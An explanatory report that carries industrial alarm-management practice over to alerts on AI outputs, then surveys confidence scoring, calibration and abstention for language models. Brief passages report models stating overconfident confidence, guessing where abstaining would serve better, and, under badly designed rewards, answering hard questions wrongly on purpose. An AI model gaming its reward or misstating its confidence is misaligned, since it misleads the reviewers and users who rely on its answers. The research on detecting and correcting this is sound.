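Three documents set out good practice. EEMUA 191 is an advisory guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. ISA-18.2, an American standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA), and IEC 62682, an international standard, contain requirements.

The central rule in industrial plants is that an alarm must call for a timely response from the operator. *Alarm Management*, a guide by the safety consultancy exida, therefore excludes messages for maintenance technicians and notices that a pump has stopped as planned. The system can still log such events or act on them automatically. EEMUA 191's definition of an alarm, as ABB quotes it, does not mention a response, but the guide's aims for reviewing alarms include a defined response for every alarm. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that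 operators need enough time to carry out the response before the situation gets worse.

To qualify as an alarm, a message must be correct and report a condition that the operator can and needs to act on. A correct message about any other condition belongs in a log or on a display.

The standards also set numerical targets. The table is based on ABB's comparison of the first edition of IEC 62682 with the third edition of EEMUA 191 (2013). The fourth edition of EEMUA 191, published in late 2024, updated terms and added material on remote sites, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

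| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate in normal operation | about 1 alarm per 10 minutes or fewer |
| Rate after a major upset | fewer than 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | under 1% |
| Share of all alarms that comes from the ten most frequent | 1–5% |
| Alarms that stay on for long periods | fewer than 5 (IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) |
| Alarms that flicker on and off | none |
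| Split by priority, lowest to highest | about 80%, 15%, 5%, and very few at the top |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. *Lead Process Safety Metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, puts the usual start of a flood at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and the end at fewer than five in ten minutes.

Emerson, another maker of control systems, says in *Alarm Management by Numbers* that these targets rest largely on what companies on the drafting committees had found practical. HSE had also commissioned a survey of chemical and power plants, which Bransby and Jenkinson described in *Alarming performance* (1998). The plants averaged about five alarms every ten minutes, so a target of one meant a large cut.

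The limit for upsets has some experimental support. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an earlier study in which researchers used video recordings of simulator training to estimate that an operator needs about 49 seconds to respond to an alarm. If people should be busy no more than 80% of the time, as older workload research suggests, each alarm takes up 49/0.8 seconds, or about a minute, which gives ten alarms in ten minutes. EEMUA set the limit before this estimate was made, so the limit was not based on it. The estimate is also an average, and Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* warns that operators can keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple.

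A plant can meet the target for the average rate and still have dangerous floods. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods. If the 3,712 alarms in Ohio had been the only ones that month, the average would have been 0.86 per ten minutes, which EEMUA's scale rates as very likely acceptable. The target for ten-minute periods would have exposed the problem, since 12 hours of flooding is about 1.7% of the month. In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), CSB told the refinery to stop judging its alarms by a single monthly average. It also asked ISA to add targets for individual floods to ISA-18.2, including their length and peak rate. According to the summary, ISA had agreed but had not finished by May 2025.

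### Rationalisation

A team decides which alarms should exist by going through them one by one, a process called rationalisation. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* lists the steps. The team checks that the alarm is valid and works out what would happen if the operator did nothing. It then records the likely cause, how to confirm it, what to do about it and how long the response takes. These answers determine the alarm's priority and the limit at which it sounds.

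Suppose a tank has an automatic cut-off that closes its inlet at 95% full. In the worst case the level rises by one percentage point a minute, and the operator needs ten minutes to confirm the problem and have someone close a valve by hand. The alarm must therefore sound at 85% or lower. If the tank often runs at 88% in normal operation, an alarm at 85% would sound when nothing is wrong. Moving the alarm to 90% would make it sound less often but leave the operator only five minutes to respond. The team would instead have to find a faster response, run the tank at a lower level or rely on the automatic cut-off alone.

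An alarm's priority depends on how bad the consequence is and how long the operator has to prevent it. *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes a grid that combines the two, so an alarm about serious damage in three minutes ranks above one about the same damage in an hour. ABB cites Milford Haven in arguing that high-priority alarms should be rare, because operators give them due attention only if there are few.

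Rationalisation can also add alarms, since the review may find dangers that no existing alarm covers. At one of the sites that Reising and Montgomery describe, the number of configured alarms rose by nearly 20%, but the average alarm rate fell by about a third.

### Deadbands and delays

A noisy measurement near its limit can set off the same alarm many times. In this invented example, a temperature alarm has a limit of 80 °C, and the system takes a reading every ten seconds:

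79.2, **80.3**, 79.7, **80.4**, 79.5, **80.6**, 79.8, **80.2**, 79.4, **80.9**, **81.3**, **81.8**

The readings in bold are above the limit. If the alarm sounds whenever the temperature rises past 80 °C and clears whenever it falls back, it sounds five times in under two minutes.

A deadband sets a lower point for clearing an alarm than for raising it. With a deadband of 1 °C, an alarm that sounds above 80 °C clears only below 79 °C. If the temperature rises above 80 °C five times without falling below 79 °C in between, the operator hears one alarm instead of five.

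A delay holds back the alarm until the temperature has stayed above the limit for a set time. With a 20-second delay, the first four crossings produce no alarm because each is over by the next reading. The alarm sounds once, at 81.8 °C, 100 seconds later than with the deadband. If every crossing had been brief, the delay would have prevented any alarm, while the deadband would still have allowed one. Whether the delay is safe depends on the response time determined during rationalisation, since 100 seconds matter far more if the operator has three minutes to respond than if the operator has an hour.

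A delay would also have removed many of the bedside alarms that Drew and colleagues studied in intensive care. Most of the confirmed episodes of ventricular tachycardia ended within 30 seconds, so a 30-second delay would have prevented their alarms. It would also have delayed the alarms for the few longer episodes by 30 seconds, which a hospital may not accept for a dangerous heart rhythm.

### Suppression, shelving and grouping

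Some alarms are useful in one state of the plant and meaningless in another. Low flow through a running pump is a problem, but a pump that is switched off should have no flow. State-based alarming changes an alarm's limit or priority, or turns it off, according to the state the system detects. NIH also describes flood suppression, which temporarily removes the alarms engineers expect to follow a known event. When a compressor shuts down, for example, the operator needs to know about the shutdown but not about every pressure and flow that drops as a result.

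These methods help only when the system identifies the state correctly. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a shut valve as open, and a suppression rule based on that signal could have hidden important alarms. But doing without these methods is also risky. After a blowout at an Oklahoma gas well killed five workers in 2018, the CSB listed the lack of rationalisation and state-based alarming among the contributing factors, as exida's *I came across an interesting blog post the other day…* reports.

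Shelving lets operators hide an alarm themselves for a limited time, for instance while a technician replaces a faulty sensor. The time limit matters because a shelved alarm that has been forgotten cannot warn anyone. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a practitioners' forum post, therefore recommends controls to ensure suppressed alarms return when they become relevant again. ABB's targets are fewer than 30 shelved alarms at a time and no unauthorised suppression.

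Grouping combines alarms with a common cause into one message. If a power supply fails and 40 instruments lose their signal, a single alarm about the power supply is more useful than 40 about the instruments. The operator should still be able to open the group, in case one of the instruments has a different fault.

### Warnings that wait until after take-off

Aircraft designers also consider whether the crew can respond when choosing the timing of warnings. On the Airbus A320, the warning system holds back many less urgent alerts from the time the aircraft reaches 80 knots on the runway until it has climbed to 1,500 feet. The pilots can do little about a fault in a minor system during those seconds, and an alert might prompt them to abandon the take-off at high speed, which can be more dangerous than flying with the fault. Warnings that may need immediate action, such as those for an engine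 fire, still appear. The crew sees the other alerts once there is time to deal with them.

The A320 delays these alerts until after take-off because of what the crew is doing, whereas a plant delays alarms to filter out noise. Better sensors would therefore reduce the need for the plant's delay but not the A320's.

### What alarm reduction has achieved

Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. About a third met the target of fewer than one, and another quarter had one to two, which EEMUA calls manageable. These results are probably better than those of the industry as a whole, since companies found it easier to supply data from their better consoles.

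Floods were much harder to prevent. Every console had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms, and only two never exceeded 20. Those two may have had no serious upset during data collection. Another 24 consoles had at least one period with more than 100 alarms, a level at which EEMUA expects operators to stop using the alarm system.

Average alarm rates tended to be lower on consoles with more thoroughly rationalised alarms and on those where engineers more often reviewed the "worst actors", the few alarms that sound most often. Rates were higher on consoles where engineers checked the average rate more frequently. Reising and Montgomery conclude that monitoring alone is not enough, though engineers may also monitor a console more closely because it has too many alarms. Their statistical model explained only about half of the variation in alarm rates between consoles.

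Several companies also described their own results:

- Engineers at one site cut the average rate by nearly 40% in a single review of the worst actors. Most of the gain came from removing duplicates and messages about routine changes.
- A second site had spent ten years on rationalisation and still had high rates. Routine tracking and repair of the worst actors reduced them by about 75% in six months, but major upsets still caused floods.
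- At a third site, the rate fell to about 67% of its starting level after rationalisation. Monthly reviews of the worst actors then brought it down to about 34%, 14% and finally 6% in the third year.

These are success stories that companies volunteered, with no control group. They suggest that regularly reviewing the alarms that go off most often is a low-effort way to start, and Reising and Montgomery recommend the same for sites with few resources.

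There is less evidence that fewer alarms make plants run better. ABB reports that an Egyptian gas plant cut its alarms from 400 per ten minutes to eight, and that its unplanned shutdowns fell from 25 a year to six. ABB did the work and sells the service, and the plant may have improved in other ways at the same time. Cutting alarms may also make operators less aware of the state of the plant. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that companies may need to remove nine alarms in ten to meet EEMUA 191, and that they struggle to do so while maintaining that awareness.

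### What carries over to warnings about AI outputs

A plant alarm usually has a known physical cause and a prescribed response. A warning that a language model's answer may be wrong often has neither. The table fills in the fields of a rationalisation record for three invented alerts:

| | Tank is over 85% full | Low confidence in this answer | This figure is not in the cited document |
|---|---|---|---|
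| Likely cause | Blocked outlet or stopped pump | Unknown | The model misread or invented the figure |
| How to confirm | Check a second level gauge | Redo the work | Open the document |
| Response | Close the inlet valve | Depends on what the reviewer finds | Correct or remove the figure |
| Time available | Ten minutes | Until someone relies on the answer | Until someone relies on the answer |

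The warning about the missing figure would pass a plant's review because the reviewer knows where to look and what to do. The low-confidence warning would probably fail. It may still be worth showing, since a vague warning can be the only sign of a serious error, but the designer should then specify how reviewers should respond. For example, a company could tell its reviewers to compare every number in a low-confidence financial answer with the source accounts. If nobody has the time or knowledge to check the answer, the system should log the warning instead of showing it, or abstain from answering.

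AI developers can use the review of worst actors almost unchanged. They can count alerts by the rule, evaluator or type of question that produced them, then repair or remove the noisiest sources. Adding an automated evaluator to an AI product is as easy as adding an alarm to a modern control system, so developers have the same reason to require a justification for each evaluator. However, a model's mistakes may have no single source that developers can repair in the way a plant replaces a faulty sensor.

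Grouping and flood suppression suit failures that affect many outputs at once. If the database behind a question-answering system goes down, thousands of answers may become unreliable within minutes. One alert about the database is better than thousands about the answers, as long as the system holds back or flags the unreliable answers.

Deadbands and delays need a score that the system measures repeatedly, such as a patient's hourly sepsis risk or a running estimate of whether a software agent is still on track, so they don't work for an answer that is scored only once. State-based suppression can work if the system reliably records the relevant state, as with the allergy filter that Masud and colleagues proposed. Shelving is easier to copy, since a reviewer could mute one type of alert for a day while a developer fixes it.

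The method behind the 49-second estimate can also set a limit for reviewers, but the plants' numerical targets do not transfer, because a plant operator has other work to do and a reviewer may do nothing but check alerts. If a reviewer needs three minutes per alert and should be busy for at most 80% of an eight-hour day, the limit is 128 alerts a day. The budget of 500 alerts in the earlier example would then require four reviewers. Timing a few dozen real reviews would give a better limit than copying one from a refinery.

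Plants also have a safeguard that many AI systems lack. If the operator misses the high-level alarm in the tank example, the automatic cut-off still closes the inlet at 95%. An AI system's incorrect answer that raises no alert may go straight to the person who relies on it. Removing a low-priority alert is therefore riskier in an AI system unless another safeguard, such as a restriction on what an agent can do without permission, limits the harm from errors that reviewers no longer see.

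## How a model signals that it may be wrong

To warn a reviewer about doubtful answers, a monitoring system needs a score that tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. It can derive this score from the model's output probabilities, the variation among several answers to the same question, a confidence estimate the model generates as text, or the model's internal activations. Engineers call any such score a confidence score and usually put it on a scale from 0 to 1.

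Reviewers who read the confidence score need it to be calibrated, meaning that its values match how often the answers are right. Using the score to pick cases for review requires discrimination, which is the score's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

Let *c* be the confidence in an answer, and let *z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is calibrated if, for every value *p*,

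P(*z* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*

so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. The usual measure of departures from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts *N* answers into bins by their score, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Suppose a model gives 600 answers with an average confidence of 95%, of which 85% are correct, and 400 answers with an average confidence of 70%, of which 65% are correct. If each group is one bin, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. The result depends on where the bins start and end, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

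The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alert rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(*c*_right > *c*_wrong) + ½ · P(*c*_right = *c*_wrong)

A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

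A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives its confidence as 90% is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5. If it gives 1,000 answers and a reviewer can check 100, the reviewer has to pick at random and will find about 10 of the 100 errors. Another model with the same accuracy might give every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. It is far too confident when it is wrong, but the reviewer would find all 100 errors by checking the 100 answers with the lowest confidence. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, therefore reports AUROC alongside ECE.

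If the scores of right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, AUROC can be calculated from *d′*, the measure of separation used earlier to choose a threshold. The formula is AUROC = Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the proportion of the curve below it. The hypothetical monitoring system with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alert rate had an AUROC of about 0.93. Recent measurements on language models are often closer to 0.7. At an AUROC of 0.72, a system that flags 10% of correct outputs would catch about 32% of errors, compared with 80% for the hypothetical system. If 3% of outputs were wrong, its alert precision would be 9%, compared with 20%.

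### Class and token probabilities

A classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where *z*ₖ is now the logit of class *k*. The largest probability serves as the confidence score. A language model does the same calculation for each token, a word or part of a word, over its whole vocabulary. To score an answer, one can average or multiply the probabilities of its tokens.

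Token probabilities describe how likely the text is, which is only indirectly related to whether it is true. A correct answer can score low because the model could have phrased it in many ways. If the model reasons in writing first, a wrong answer can score high. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model writes the final one, so the answer's tokens are nearly certain whether or not the reasoning was sound.

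In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that they trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average probability of the answer's tokens was far too high as an estimate of the chance that the answer was correct (ECE 0.36), and would have misled a reviewer who took it at face value. But it separated correct answers from wrong ones better than any other signal they compared on that dataset (AUROC 0.72), so it was the best of those signals for choosing which answers to check.

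Many users cannot obtain token probabilities. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) queried five open models through a cloud service for *Wrong with Confidence*, and every call returned empty probability fields. Stated confidence is sometimes a good substitute. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compared methods for detecting errors in machine translation, using two models and five language pairs. Stated confidence beat both token probability and entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, in five of the ten combinations. The two internal measures never significantly beat every form of stated confidence.

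### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities, and its confidence is the largest average. Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, in *DEGRE* (2026), a study of medical images, add the entropy of the averaged probabilities as a measure of disagreement:

*H* = −Σₖ *p̄*ₖ log *p̄*ₖ

However, this entropy mixes disagreement between models with uncertainty they share. If two models both give a scan a 50% chance of showing a tumour, the average is 50% and the entropy is one bit. Both figures are the same if one model gives 99% and the other 1%. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models isolates the disagreement, leaving 0 bits in the first case and about 0.92 bits in the second.

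DEGRE trains a small network to predict an ensemble's errors from the ensemble's confidence and entropy. Across twelve datasets, this reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve by 68% on average compared with an ordinary ensemble. This area is the average error rate as a system drops more and more of its least confident answers, so lower is better. The improvement is promising, but some test sets were tiny. Judging by the reported percentages, one set of head scans had only 30 images, so a couple of errors could change that result a lot.

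Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. Models trained on the same mislabelled scans can all be confident and wrong, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable. Training several large language models is also expensive, so developers more often ask one model the same question several times.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Incompatible answers suggest that the model has no stable answer (*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, 2026).

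To turn this into a confidence score, a system samples perhaps five answers, groups those with the same meaning, and uses the share of answers in the largest group. Four answers of "1912" and one of "1915" give a confidence of 0.8. Short answers are easy to group, but comparing long reports usually requires another model, which also makes mistakes. Sampling more answers also takes more computation.

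A simple check for disagreement between a model's own answers worked well in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions twice. The same model then judged whether the two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%.

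That is a large improvement, but a quarter of the remaining answers were still wrong. In those cases GPT-5 gave the same wrong answer twice or judged two different answers to be consistent. More samples would catch some unstable answers that happened to match, but not errors that the model repeats every time.

### Confidence stated in words

Asking the model for its confidence as a percentage works with any service and costs almost nothing. A number given before the model reasons can reflect only the question, while one given afterwards can also reflect the reasoning and the answer.

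ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a percentage with each of 200 multiple-choice answers. They scored the replies with the Brier score, the average of (*c* − *z*)², where lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% would score 0.1875. The models ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and five were worse than the random guesser.

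The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which complicates such comparisons. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states "90%" would score 0.09, better than any model in the study, even though its stated confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of questions. Had it always stated 82.7%, it would have scored 0.143, so its actual score of 0.103 reflects some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Part of that task was easy because the benchmark included questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

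On more ordinary tasks, models often report only high confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three small open models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones. Larger models do somewhat better. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.73 for Claude Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini on safety-related tasks.

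Most users never ask a model for its confidence as a percentage and see only hedges such as "I think" or "might". Sadi and colleagues tested whether these hedges were informative. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each both with and without a key detail. For example, one incomplete question was "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. The models hedged 25% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones, and hedging identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, but many products give similar instructions.

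### Probes and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. To build one, researchers collect many answers, mark each as right or wrong, and record the model's activations φ for each. They then fit weights θ so that σ(θ·φ) predicts whether an answer is right, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This requires marked answers and access to the model's internals, and the fitted weights may not work for other kinds of questions.

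Damani and colleagues compared a probe with other signals on HotpotQA and on six datasets that they had not used in training:

| Signal | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, new datasets | ECE, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to predict errors | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
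| Stated confidence after calibration training | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The probe had a fairly low expected calibration error on HotpotQA, but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and its calibration was much worse on new datasets. It was a linear probe on the last layer of one small model, so other probes may do better. The second trained model was much more flexible, but it also got worse on unfamiliar questions.

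Detectors of unfamiliar inputs instead check whether a case resembles the training data. The energy score, a common example, combines a classifier's logits into one number, −log Σ exp(*z*ₖ), which tends to be higher for unfamiliar images. Such a detector can flag a type of scan that was absent from the training data, but it can't be relied on to flag a hard-to-read scan of a familiar type. It may also flag unusual cases that the model handles correctly.

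In *DEGRE*, the methods differed in the kinds of images they caught. On a set of brain scans, the ordinary ensemble rejected seven errors and 36 ambiguous images but no unfamiliar ones. ODIN, another detector of unfamiliar inputs, rejected six errors and 28 unfamiliar images but no ambiguous ones. The energy score did badly on all six datasets with detailed results. On the 30 head scans, it ranked errors worse than random ordering, which may be due to how the researchers applied it as well as to the method itself.

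### What recalibration can fix

If scores are consistently too high or too low, developers can correct them using answers that people have already marked. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides the logits by a number *T* before converting them into probabilities. A *T* above 1 pulls overconfident scores towards the middle. Developers choose the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit the marked answers.

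With two classes and *T* = 2, temperature scaling changes scores of 99%, 95% and 80% to 91%, 81% and 67%. The order stays the same because dividing two logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. A reviewer with time for 100 cases would therefore receive the same 100, and the AUROC would not change. The same is true of any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can reorder some cases because the top probability depends on all the logits, but the method is not designed to improve the order.

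Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function that never decreases, so it can give two cases the same score but cannot reverse their order. In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), it reduced the ECE from 0.325 to 0.164, but the area under the risk–coverage curve only from 0.079 to 0.076. The paper describes the smaller change as better error discrimination, but it could come entirely from ties. Nguyen Hong and colleagues likewise found that recalibration left most of their risk–coverage results close to the baseline.

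Recalibration is still worthwhile if the threshold depends on costs. In an earlier example, an alert was justified whenever an output had more than about a 5% chance of being wrong. A system can apply that rule directly only if outputs given a 5% chance of being wrong are wrong about 5% of the time. If the budget fixes the number of alerts, recalibration doesn't change which cases reviewers receive.

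### Calibration in the review queue

A score can be calibrated over all answers but misleading for the ones reviewers see. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 answers a score of 90%. Half the answers are routine, and 98% of those are right. The other half are unusual, and 82% of those are right. Together they contain 10 + 90 = 100 errors, which matches the 10% error rate the score implies, so the score is calibrated overall. If the company approves routine answers automatically and sends reviewers only the unusual ones, the reviewers will expect 50 errors, but there will be 90.

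A score that is calibrated across all cases can be miscalibrated in the review queue if the queue was chosen using information the score lacks. If the score is calibrated at every value and the system selects cases by that score alone, it stays calibrated in the queue. But real queues often also depend on other things, such as a customer's complaint, the topic or a second detector, and each of these may be related to whether the answer is wrong.

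The remedy is calibration within groups, which requires the score to match accuracy for each group *g* separately:

P(*z* = 1 | *c* = *p*, group = *g*) = *p*

In the example, routine answers would get a score of 98% and unusual ones 82%. Correcting each group separately can change the order of the cases, unlike a single rescaling. The AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.72, and a reviewer who checks 100 of the lowest-scoring answers finds about 18 errors instead of 10.

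Calibration often differs between groups of cases. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on unanswerable ones. After Wang and colleagues trained a model for calibration, its accuracy was 39% lower on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. A single correction for all tasks doesn't remove such gaps. Shi and colleagues found an expected calibration error of 0.14 to 0.18 within individual datasets even after rescaling had lowered the overall figure. The basic form of conformal prediction, which uses marked cases to limit a system's error rate, has a similar weakness because its guarantee holds only on average over all cases.

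Calibration within groups needs enough marked answers in every group. With 50 answers, an estimated accuracy of 82% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the correction may be mostly noise. Someone also has to name the groups in advance. A group of "unusual" answers might include a subgroup that is only 60% right, and the score would still mislead reviewers about that subgroup. The correction also goes out of date if the mix of questions changes.

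### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn more reward. In ordinary training on questions with known answers, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whatever the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues instead gave the reward

*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

which subtracts a Brier penalty. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected reward works out to *p*² − (*c* − *p*)². The model therefore earns most by stating *c* = *p*, and among possible answers it earns most by giving the one most likely to be right. With an even chance of being right, stating 50% earns 0.25 on average and stating 90% earns 0.09.

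Some penalties that encourage honest probabilities can also encourage deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0, so the model would do better by answering hard questions wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards can cause this kind of exploitation in practice, and that accuracy fell mostly on harder questions.

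On HotpotQA, calibration training cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 while accuracy stayed about the same, at 62% compared with 63%. The AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69. The ranking improvement carried over to the new datasets, but the calibration carried over only partly, with an ECE of 0.21. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the reward encourages calibration but does not guarantee it, so developers still have to check calibration on separate data.

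Wang and colleagues had less success when they applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B. The ECE fell, but the AUROC did not rise. The model kept stating one of a few high confidence values, and training changed how often it used each one until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model produces, and this model almost never stated a low confidence. Damani and colleagues may have had an easier task, because they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of their questions, which left a visible reason for doubt.

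To widen the range before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues trained the model on examples with varied confidence levels. They sampled 50 answers per question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and that answer's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers were right, a right answer got a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. This preparation improved both calibration and discrimination for five training methods across 16 benchmarks. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use the area under the risk–coverage curve as the training objective. They report better results than methods that reward correctness or calibration, which makes sense if the score is meant for choosing cases.

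### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers who optimise for such scores end up with models that guess. In one test, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's.

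They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score above zero only when *p* exceeds *t*. When the threshold *t* is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. In the 2026 article, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero at this penalty, so each would have done better by never answering. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

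The argument establishes an incentive, and the experiments show that accuracy scores make a useful abstention method look worse, but neither shows how much of today's overconfidence comes from benchmarks. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), another cause is that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones. Changing the benchmarks would not change that preference.

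### Confidently wrong answers

The most serious failure for selective alerting is a wrong answer with a high confidence score. Suppose that 60 of the 300 daily errors in the running example score above 0.95, along with 8,000 correct outputs. To catch those 60 errors, the system would have to send reviewers all 8,060 cases, of which only 0.7% are wrong. Any threshold that keeps the number of alerts within the reviewers' capacity would miss these errors.

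Hedging offers even less protection. If the models that Sadi and colleagues tested behaved the same way in that stream, flagging every hedged answer would produce about 1,150 alerts a day and miss 226 of the 300 errors. When the researchers removed a key detail from the questions, the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39% to 52%. But the share of wrong answers that the models hedged rose only from 22% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance.

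Combining several confidence signals helps only if they fail on different cases. If a false claim appears often in the training data, its tokens are probable, repeated samples contain it, and the model's stated confidence is high. Other models trained on similar data may make the same error, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to flag the question. To catch such an error, a system needs evidence that the model did not use or used incorrectly. It can compare a figure with the cited document, run the code the model wrote, or have someone check a few high-confidence answers chosen at random.

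## Abstaining to keep the error rate on answered cases low

A confidence score can also determine which cases a system answers. When the score falls below a threshold, the system abstains and leaves the case to a person or a slower method. If the score tends to rank wrong answers below right ones, a smaller share of the remaining answers will be wrong. The designer has to choose the threshold and find out how far to trust the apparent error rate at that threshold.

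### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and an abstention costs *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the reviewer's time and the delay. If the system's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, because that is the chance of an error. Abstaining costs *d* whatever the answer would have been. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

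1 − *p* > *d*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *d*

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked in the 1950s on machines that read characters. If a review is a tenth as bad as an error (*d* = 0.1), the system should abstain whenever its answer has less than a 90% chance of being right. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so the system should never abstain when *d* is above 0.5.

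The rule requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose *d* is 0.1 and a model is right on only 80% of the answers it gives with 92% confidence. The system would answer these cases at an average loss of 0.2, twice the loss from abstaining. Recalibration would lower the model's confidence on them to 80%, and the system would abstain.

Kalai and colleagues proposed a penalty for benchmarks under which a guess raises the expected score only if *p* exceeds a stated threshold *t*. This is equivalent to Chow's rule with *d* = 1 − *t*.

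*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies a similar idea while a language model is still reasoning. At every token, the model can stop and either refuse or defer, which earns a fixed reward that represents how useful that fallback is. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and stopping earns 0.7, the model should stop once its chance of reaching a right answer drops below 70%. This could reduce computing time as well as errors, because the model doesn't have to finish reasoning that is unlikely to lead to a right answer.

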